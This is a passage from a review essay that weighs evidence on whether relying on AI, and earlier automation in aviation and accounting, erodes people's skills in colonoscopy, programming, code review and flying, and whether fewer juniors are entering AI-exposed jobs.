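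Margondai and colleagues doubt for a different reason that doctors really lost skill, because neither adenomas per procedure nor advanced adenomas fell significantly. Neither result is strong evidence against a loss of skill. Adenomas per procedure fell by 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall missed statistical significance because the measure varies so much from patient to patient. Advanced adenomas held steady, so the study found no sign that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. But these growths are so rare that a fall of a fifth would have been well within the margin of error, so the study cannot rule one out.

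In a letter published under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a kinder interpretation called skill reallocation. When a tool reliably handles part of a task, doctors practise that part less and focus more on others, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular work with the tool off. The published results show no improvement elsewhere to support this interpretation, though doctors may well have shifted their attention in this way.

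In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov noted that the detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are harder to see and can also become cancer. The study team agreed that including them might make the effect larger. They described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials that pay close attention to control conditions and changes over time. One of them, Yuichi Mori, told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

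### What happened when the tool went away

A doctor with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI left doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when the tool was on. If doctors got used to waiting for the tool to highlight something, the habit might persist on days when it was off, but it might also fade once the tool was permanently removed.

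In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this at three Norwegian clinics. Mori worked on both studies. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

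| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors found growths about as often after the tool was removed as they had before it arrived. Their odds of finding one were 7% lower, with a range from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range excludes a fall in the odds as large as the 31% in Poland, but it may be too narrow because there were only six doctors. Three of the six had a lower rate at the end, and three had a higher one.

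Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days of the same week, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also ignores growths under 5 mm, which count towards the Polish rate if they are adenomas. A doctor who had begun to overlook only the smallest growths would score worse on the Polish measure but the same on the Norwegian one. The tool also didn't help the experienced Norwegians, some of whom found its sound alerts disturbing. If they never relied on it, their performance would change little once it was removed.

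The inexperienced doctors found more growths with AI, but most of that gain disappeared without it. After adjusting for which doctor did each procedure, their odds of finding a growth were only 3% higher at the end than at the start, despite well over a year of extra practice. This could be a failure to learn, or it could be normal, since a study by Schult and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues cite, found that trainees' rates levelled off after their first 300 procedures. We can't tell which, because the Norwegian trial had no trainees who worked without AI throughout. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

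A longer study in Japan found no decline either. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists for three years at a hospital where some procedures used AI and others did not. In procedures without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. This design is closer to that of the Polish study, because the doctors were still using AI at other times. But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, and those improvements might hide a small loss.

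*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the Japanese study, calls it robust evidence that AI doesn't deskill endoscopists. That is too strong a claim for a study of one hospital, especially as the editorial notes that developers of the AI tool were on the research team. The editorial also reports that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, though every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

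*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, reports that doctors found more small growths with AI, but larger adenomas and cancers turned up more often in procedures without it. The rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high without AI. The letter suggests that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, a doctor's detection rate could rise while the doctor got worse at finding the most dangerous growths. But experienced doctors seem unlikely to have overlooked half of all invasive cancers because a screen was marking small polyps, so the two groups of patients may have differed despite the researchers' efforts to match them. If they did, the reassuring comparison of detection rates is also less reliable.

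Evidence from other parts of medicine is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI and found only the Polish study, although the Norwegian and Japanese studies also address this. For breast screening, Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. This finding concerns effort on the day and doesn't show what happens to radiologists after a year with AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* briefly describes a study by Sundaresan and Güler (2025), which found that emergency department staff improved more slowly with experience after their hospital adopted an algorithm that makes recommendations. That looks more like a failure to learn than a loss of skill.

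Together, the clinical studies make a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists look less likely than the Polish result alone suggests. A temporary drop in attention on days without AI is still quite possible, and it would still harm patients.

### Programmers whose practice looks AI-assisted

In software, it is often hard to find out who used AI. Song Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete for a skill rating. Anyone can use AI while practising, and the site keeps no record of it. Yao therefore looked for three signs of AI use in how people practised and combined them into a single score: solving more problems on the first attempt, making fewer attempts per solved problem, and less often resubmitting within half an hour of a failure.

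A good programmer might also get things right first time, so a high score could reflect skill rather than AI use. Yao checked this with data from before the AI tools came out and found that higher-rated users had, if anything, slightly lower scores. This is some evidence that the score isn't just a measure of skill, but it doesn't prove that the score measures AI use.

Other results give more reason to doubt that AI caused the pattern. Newer users practised in a more AI-like way, but users who joined shortly before the tools came out had practised in much the same way at the same stage of their careers. The gap between the newest and oldest users was largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest ones, where AI was most likely to supply a correct first answer. Yao accepts that a gradual change in how people practise could explain the pattern as well as AI does.

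He then compared the score with changes in users' ratings after ChatGPT came out. Among 5,283 users with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, a score one standard deviation higher went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or about 6% of the 300-point average gain among all the users he compared. Among 1,407 users on those contests' rosters, he found no clear relationship. But the difference between the two groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it depends partly on which users stayed active. With the loosest rule for counting a user as active, a higher score went with smaller gains among the contestants too.

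The ratings are also imperfect evidence of what people can do alone. Codeforces had no rule against AI in its contests until September 2024, and it can't enforce the one it has now. A lower rating might mean that a user had learned less or had used AI less effectively during the contest.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest avoids this problem. Teams of three compete in person without their own devices, so their scores reflect what they can do without AI. Among contestants who had started on Codeforces after AI tools appeared, those whose practice had shifted more towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.12 more for each standard deviation of shift, against an average of 4.8. This estimate is based on 67 people, and its uncertainty range just includes zero. Yao takes the relationship seriously mainly because it was stronger than among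 people who had started before AI (p = 0.028 for the difference).

Yao's results don't show that AI helps talented programmers to learn, because contestants had to reach the finals through qualifying rounds that also restricted outside help. Suppose 100 promising programmers take up AI. Twenty use it to understand harder problems and improve, while 80 let it write their solutions and stop learning. If only the 20 qualify, the AI users in the finals will do very well, even though AI held back the other 80. Yao offers much the same explanation, that the contests screen out people who let AI replace their practice. He can't tell whether this happened, because he doesn't observe how anyone used AI.

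The two findings also use different measures, so they aren't exact opposites. In the open pool, Yao related ratings to how AI-like a user's practice was. Among the finalists, he related team scores to how much each person's practice had changed. When he applied the measure of change to the open pool, the relationship with ratings disappeared. Because the proxy is so uncertain, the study is better evidence that practice records can fail to show what people have learned than that AI use slows learning.

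### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) drew on much better records of who used AI, taken from the AI tools' logs. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it joins the main program.

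The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. By comparing each developer's output before and after they took up AI, and with other developers' output in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that adoption and continued use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI.

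Code review changed as much as code writing did. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an automated checker reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Only 21% of pull requests received a written comment from a human reviewer, down from 39%.

These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes, because the total number of pull requests more than tripled. For every 100 pull requests before, there are now about 310, and the number that get no human review has risen roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. Reviews with a written comment fell as a share but rose in number, from 39 to about 65. The pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer writes about as many of these as before. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

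AI took over most of the code writing at this company, but each person still did about as much careful reviewing as before. If people learn to recognise faults mainly by reviewing code, they are still getting about as much practice. But if they learn mainly by writing code and finding out why it fails, as Shen and Tamkin's trial with a new programming library suggests, they have lost most of that practice. The company's records can't show which is true, because nobody tested the reviewers.

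### What reversions can reveal

He and colleagues looked for harm by measuring reversions, pull requests that undo an earlier change. These fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They also found that in the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. If a lot of badly broken code had got past the reviewers, developers would have had to undo much of it quickly.

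A slower decline in checking skill could fail to show up in these figures, however, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo it. If staff could no longer recognise faults at all, the reversion rate would be zero. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and staff later discover half of them and reverse the changes. The reversion rate is 2%. If AI doubles the number of faults to 80 and staff now discover only a quarter, the rate is still 2%, but the number of faults left in the program has tripled from 20 to 60.

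People also often correct a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Developers' bug fixes grew 2.6 times, while their pull requests overall grew 1.8 times. Some fixes may have cleared up old problems that nobody had had time for, and others may have repaired new AI-written code. He and colleagues had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't separate the two. A count of early reversals would also miss faults that cause trouble only after months, such as a security hole or code that nobody can maintain.

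The study records whether a pull request is itself a reversal and credits it to the person who made it. If one developer's AI-written change breaks something and a colleague undoes it, the reversal appears in the colleague's record. The company-wide share of reversals is still informative, but the finding that AI-labelled pull requests are less likely to be reversals doesn't show how often colleagues reverse AI-written code. Measuring that would require tracing each reversal back to the change it undid.

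Reviewers may have noticed that AI-written code needed more attention. After the target was set, AI-labelled pull requests got about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. The extra comments could mean that reviewers were finding more faults, or that they were asking what the code was for.

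### Call-centre staff during outages

An AI outage is a useful test because staff don't choose when it happens and can't prepare for it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a call centre where an AI assistant helped agents handle customers' chats. The assistant raised productivity most among new and less skilled agents. According to Yao's summary, agents who had used the assistant handled chats faster during outages than they had before getting it.

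This is the opposite of the Polish result, possibly because of what the tools showed people. Customers ask many of the same questions, so an agent who sees a good answer a few times can remember it. An experienced doctor who sees a box around a growth on a screen knows there is something to look at, but learns little about how to search the rest of the bowel. This is only a guess, and help with routine work doesn't always teach. Yao also mentions a study by Kanazawa and colleagues in which AI route suggestions made less skilled taxi drivers more productive without improving their skill.

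The outage result is evidence that people don't become helpless as soon as AI stops working, but it is weaker evidence about skill in general. Agents get faster with experience anyway, so the fair comparison is with colleagues who had spent as long in the job without AI. Speed is also a poor measure of accuracy, because an agent who has learned a wrong answer from the assistant will give it just as quickly during an outage.

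### Whether anyone measured the catching of AI errors

None of these studies measured how often people caught an AI's mistakes. The clinical studies and the outage result concern how people performed without AI, Yao's study concerns learning, and He and colleagues measured output and what happened to it afterwards. But each workplace produces events that a researcher could count.

| Setting | What the study measured | What would count as catching an AI error |
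|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway | How often doctors found growths | A doctor finds a growth the tool missed, or dismisses a mark on healthy tissue |
| Codeforces and its elite contests | Ratings and problems solved | A programmer rejects a faulty AI solution before submitting it |
| Software company | Pull requests, reviews and reversions | A reviewer identifies a fault in AI-written code |
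| Call centre | Time taken to handle chats | An agent corrects or ignores a wrong suggestion |

Some of these events are common. Pedersen and colleagues note that false marks can be exhausting, so doctors who use such tools probably dismiss many of them. A video of the procedure would show which marks the doctor ignored, but finding growths that both the doctor and the tool missed would take a second examination.

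The software company's records already link each review comment to the code it refers to, so an experienced engineer could read a sample of comments on AI-written changes and judge which ones identified a real fault. That would give the number of faults caught, but not the catch rate, because nobody knows how many the reviewers missed.

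## What happened to pilots, accountants and chess players under earlier automation

People have used generative AI widely for only about four years, so nobody can yet study someone who has relied on it for most of a career. Airline pilots come closer to that, because computers have steered their aircraft, followed the planned route and checked for faults for decades. Researchers have tested what pilots can still do without that help.

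### Pilots after years with automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which works out the route and follows it. At the rate they had flown over the previous 12 months, the hours with the computer would take about 21 years.

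The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. On arrival, they missed 5 of 48 assigned altitudes without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. They missed 1 of 48 with full automation, and automation had no statistically significant effect in this phase. Only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised with all these aids off. The pilots had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 of 32 with both off, so the problem was probably the mixture of manual and automatic control.

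The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the computer, using radio beacons and charts. All 16 had trained to do this, but none still practised it.

| Step in navigating without the computer | Pilots who got it wrong (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 |
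| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 |

Nearly all the pilots could still work the equipment, but only one made no errors. Most errors came later, when a pilot had to find the aircraft's position on the chart and decide what to do next.

In another test, the researchers made the pilot's altimeter lag behind the true altitude and disabled the system that warns of this fault. This is close to a confident error, because a pilot had to compare the altimeter with other instruments to be sure it was wrong. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 followed the faulty altimeter more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who never looked at the other altimeters and seven of the 11 who did. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

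The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and these 16 had not taken the same tests earlier in their careers, so some of their errors may have nothing to do with lost skill. Most had never flown to the airport in the simulation, and their copilot had been told not to point out problems, though a real copilot would. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that gives better evidence of decline. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills lasted well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Reviewing AI output is much more like these mental tasks than like steering.

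Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing. Among the 16 pilots they studied, those whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With so few pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The cause could also run the other way, if pilots who navigate badly find it harder to stay interested.

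In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

The two studies used different measures, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the intact hand control of the 747 pilots. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the average deviation from the ideal path. A pilot could become less precise without making more of the errors that Casner and colleagues counted. Pilots were also not randomly assigned to long-haul work, so part of the gap may come from differences in age or in the aircraft they were used to. Still, the result is a reason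 not to rely on seniority. A radiologist with 25 years' experience may be out of practice if AI has read most of the scans for the last two years.

### Regulators encouraged practice but did not measure it

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), in response to an increase in manual handling errors in flight data. The alert encouraged airlines to include hand flying in training and to give pilots chances to practise it on ordinary flights, for example when the workload was low.

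Three years later, auditors found that the FAA couldn't tell how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016). Of nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in any. A pilot who conducted proficiency checks told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid making mistakes while being graded.

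Pilots' opinions of their own skill are a poor substitute for testing. The audit describes a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew manoeuvres using only basic instruments. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4. Yet 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

The FAA has since given more detailed advice. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) told airlines to avoid quotas for hand flying unless they had scientific evidence for them. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) warned that pilots know many hand-flown exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their underlying skill, and recommended adding unexpected scenarios. Airlines don't have to follow this advice. A bulletin from the European regulator EASA, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), is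 also only a recommendation, and it is more cautious about hand flying on commercial flights.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of the 23 airlines surveyed admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand. Respondents also commented that less experienced pilots practised less, and that pilots avoided hand flying for fear that the airline's flight-data monitoring would flag their deviations. A hospital that recorded every miss on days without AI might discourage clinicians from practising without it in the same way.

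Even so, the Office of Inspector General says that better automated systems, and better training in their use, have contributed to the country's impressive aviation safety record.

### Minimum practice set by law

Some rules set a minimum amount of practice. The US Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires a nuclear reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep a licence active. Gan and Gan describe the other requirements. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift duties under supervision before returning. Every operator also takes an annual operating test and practises specified abnormal events each year, on a simulator where necessary. Airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

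The pilots' quota covers the parts of a flight they usually still fly by hand. A pilot could meet it without ever navigating from a chart or diagnosing a faulty altimeter, the kinds of task that gave the 747 pilots the most trouble. The reactor rules deal with this problem better because the annual exercises give operators practice they don't get on ordinary shifts, when the plant is mostly running normally.

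A similar rule could require radiologists to read a minimum number of scans without AI each quarter, read under supervision if they fell short, and take an annual test on difficult cases. Nobody has the evidence to choose the minimum, so the FAA's objection to quotas without scientific support would apply too. But a rough minimum might still be better than none while researchers collect the data.

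### Accountants who lost a routine task

In *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI*, Rinta-Kahila describes an accounting company that stopped using software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of things such as buildings and machines as they age. The software followed fixed rules and didn't use machine learning. After relying on it for years, the accountants found they couldn't do the work themselves and had to relearn it.

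Fixed-asset accounting is tedious, and its errors can be hard to see. Suppose a client buys a machine for $100,000 and expects it to last ten years. The client's accounts might show the machine losing $10,000 in value a year, while tax law allows larger deductions in the early years. If an accountant uses an outdated tax rule, the schedule of deductions can be wrong even though its totals add up.

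The company learned of the problem only when a client found errors in reports that the accountants had prepared by hand. It then had to hire the software's supplier to correct them. The accountants had sent out the reports without noticing the errors, so they had lost some checking skill as well as the ability to do the task.

Rinta-Kahila found that the accountants had stopped checking the software's reports, keeping up with matters such as tax law, and following what the software was doing. Some of their knowledge may have been out of date rather than forgotten, which practising the old method would not have fixed. They had little reason to check the software because it was almost flawless, much as in Trattner's accuracy paradox.

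This is one company, and researchers have more reason to study a company that ran into trouble than one whose staff coped. Its accounting manager still thinks the software is highly beneficial and blames his team's complacency. He may be right about the software if the hours it saved over the years outweighed the effort of relearning the task.

### Calculators and chess computers

Other tools seem to have left people's skills intact or improved them. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of calculator use, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and Ellington (2003), in which students became better at both mathematical operations and problem solving.

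A student using a calculator still has to choose the right calculation and interpret the result. If a school is taking 130 children on a trip in 40-seat buses, for example, the student has to know to divide 130 by 40, and then to see that the answer, 3.25, means the school needs four buses. Spending less time on long division may leave more time to practise this kind of reasoning. But gains in test scores are harder to interpret if students could also use calculators in the test, and classroom studies can't show what happens to adults who never divide by hand again.

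Chess provides evidence from competition. *When the Scaffold Stays On* summarises a study by Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in which training with chess computers raised players' Elo ratings by roughly 11 points a year. The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, the expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, is

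1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An 11-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.516, barely better than even. If the gains continued at that rate for ten years, the lead would be 110 points and the expected score would be 0.65. Most of the gains went to lower-rated players, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat.

Chess players used the computer as an opponent and still had to find every move themselves. Someone with no strong opponent nearby could now play against one every evening. Competitions also banned computer help, so ratings measured unaided performance.

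### What separates the good outcomes from the bad

| Case | What the person still did | How the person's own errors came to light | Skill without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players | Chose every move | They lost games | Improved |
| Students with calculators | Decided what to calculate | Teachers marked their work | No harm found |
| Pilots, steering | Usually flew take-offs and landings | The aircraft left its path | Mostly intact, less precise on long-haul fleets |
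| Pilots, navigating | Supervised the computer | Rarely, because the computer made the decisions | Weak |
| Accountants | Sent out the reports | A client complained | Lost, then relearned |

Which skills people keep probably depends most on what the tool leaves them to do. The 747 pilots are the best evidence for this, because the same 16 people could still steer, which they did on most flights, but struggled with the navigation that the computer had taken over. The type of skill must also explain some of the difference, since hand control lasted in the 1971 experiment even though the pilots had no practice for four months.

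By this standard, doctors who use AI in colonoscopy are in a better position than programmers who use coding agents. The doctor still steers the camera, decides where to look and judges each mark the tool makes. A coding agent can write, test and repair a program from a short request, leaving the programmer to review the result. A radiologist whose AI tool drafts the whole report is closer to the programmer's position.

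Quick feedback helps only when it concerns a person's own decisions. A pilot who watches the computer follow the right course doesn't find out whether they would have chosen it. Programmers who write their own code learn within seconds if it crashes, but may not hear of a security hole for months. A laboratory can tell an endoscopist whether a growth they removed was an adenoma, but a growth they missed may go undiscovered for years. In both jobs, feedback takes longest for the faults that nobody noticed, so quick feedback protects oversight skills less than it protects chess skills.

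Contests without the tool give people a reason to keep their skills. A chess player who relied entirely on the computer in training would soon lose at tournaments. Some Codeforces users enter similar in-person programming contests, but most working programmers never do. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study regularly worked without AI, but this was part of a trial's schedule, not a test they had to pass. Employers could test staff without AI, though the FAA's experience suggests that the tests should include cases the staff haven't rehearsed.

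Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. The chess players and students were also trying to learn, while the pilots and accountants were trying to get a job done, and that difference could explain much of the pattern. If it does, the outlook for doctors and programmers is worse, because they mostly use AI to get a job done.

The evidence also mainly covers people who learned the skill before they came to depend on the tool. Casner and colleagues studied 16 Boeing 747 pilots, all of whom had considerable early training in flying and navigating by hand, and they warn that their findings may not hold if airlines cut back on such training. Their study therefore leaves open Bainbridge's question about the next generation of supervisors. In programming, that generation would include people who have used AI since their first course.

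## Hiring figures and surveys on the supply of future experts

A profession will have experts to check AI output in 20 years only if enough beginners enter it now and get the practice they need to become experts. Hiring records and counts of training posts are fairly good evidence of how many people enter, but they contain almost nothing about what those people practise.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

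In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could in principle take over, and divided them into five groups. Software development and customer service are among the more exposed jobs.

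Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, they would now employ 110 young people for every 100 at the start. They employ 89, a shortfall of 19% (1 − 89/110). In July 2025, the shortfall was 15% by the same measure.

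Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. Young workers already in exposed jobs didn't leave them more often than before. Firms mainly hired fewer new young workers, so today's juniors are still gaining experience, but fewer people are starting after them.

The gap was also concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their own work. If AI is causing this pattern, fewer people are entering the same jobs where the remaining juniors are most likely to lose practice.

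Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018, and adjusted for other differences between the jobs. The ranges below are based on their standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% range |
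|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15 points | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 points | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for education halves the estimate. This may be because the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, who would then have struggled even without AI. Or AI may be best at the formal knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

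The ADP payroll sample may also overstate the national gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed jobs. From 2022 to 2024, that gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was more than 20 points in both. They conflict on education, health and public administration, where the ADP data show young people's employment growing 7 points more slowly in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones, while the survey shows it growing 25 points faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of this conflict. The evidence of a shrinking intake is therefore much stronger for software and finance than for hospitals.

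### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

An occupation is exposed if AI could do much of its work, whether or not a given employer uses AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, updated May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger looked instead at which employers had adopted generative AI. They used LinkedIn résumés and job adverts covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work, and 10,433 firms had.

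Junior employment moved similarly at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment kept rising. The 9% gap also appears when juniors are compared with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which rules out any shock that hit a firm's whole staff equally. When Hosseini and Lichtinger counted from the date of each firm's first such advert, junior employment was 8% lower after two years.

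Slower hiring again explains most of the fall, but the paper's estimate that adopters' junior hiring dropped by about 80% is probably far too high. Adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, relative to other firms, and the 80% comes from dividing this by an earlier average of 5.06. That average appears to cover all firms, but adopters are about 4.3 times the average size, since they make up 3.7% of the firms and 16% of the employment. If they hired juniors in proportion to their size, they used to hire about 22 a quarter, and the drop is nearer 18%.

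The job adverts give a more direct clue about training. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in adverts for junior posts. Tasks previously done by senior staff didn't become detectably more common in those adverts, so there is no sign that juniors were given harder work to replace the routine work they lost. These estimates are imprecise, and an advert is only a rough guide to what someone does all day.

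A 9% gap between two groups of firms could also open while the total number of beginners stays the same, if adopters turn away graduates and other firms hire them. Those graduates would then learn from different people, which is the change Ide warns about in a model of apprenticeship. Nobody has yet traced where they went.

### Interest rates and earlier over-hiring

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026), by two Google economists, argues that the rate rises explain the early fall in junior employment better than AI does. Job adverts in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. An earlier version of the payroll study found a decline in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers. Almost half of that decline had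 happened by June 2023, too early for many large companies to have reorganised their work around a chatbot.

They also point out that a general hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. Everyone gets a year older, so there are no 22-year-olds left and the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. The older groups stay the same size because younger workers move up into them. In the adverts Iscenko and Curto Millet studied, junior and senior vacancies fell roughly together, as they would in a general hiring freeze.

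The interest-rate explanation is weaker for the later period, because the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. In their reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that rates affect employment overall but not that they explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Both sides rely on the same 2020 study of which jobs are most affected when rates rise. The Google economists cite its finding that easily automated work is affected more, while the payroll study uses its data and finds that AI-exposed jobs are, if anything, less sensitive to rates. That measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may be a poor guide to office work in 2022.

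Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the idea another way and found that adopters hadn't cut junior jobs more than other firms after earlier unexpected changes in interest rates. But their test only runs to 2021, before the steepest rate increases in four decades.

SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, lists over-hiring in the pandemic as another possible cause. The payroll data allow a rough check. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since dropped about 30 points. The first 13 points of that drop reversed the earlier rise, and this reversal was complete by November 2022. The remaining 17 points came afterwards, so over-hiring alone doesn't explain them well.

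Interest rates and the end of the boom probably caused much of the early fall, and AI has probably contributed more since. Employers may also have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest this but couldn't test it. If those employers overestimated AI, hiring could recover. Graduates who aren't hired miss the same practice whatever the reason, so the cause matters mainly for how long the shortage lasts.

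### Graduates who still find work

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no effect on unemployment. They used the monthly US household survey up to August 2026 to study 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They compared each summer with earlier ones because graduates' unemployment always rises then. Unemployment in summer 2026 was not unusual, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change that result.

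This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in work for graduates. It is much weaker evidence about future experts, because a computing graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. Unemployment could stay flat while fewer people started careers in software. The survey also includes few people in any one occupation and age group, so a large fall in work for programmers alone might barely change the average for all graduates.

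### Training posts in medicine

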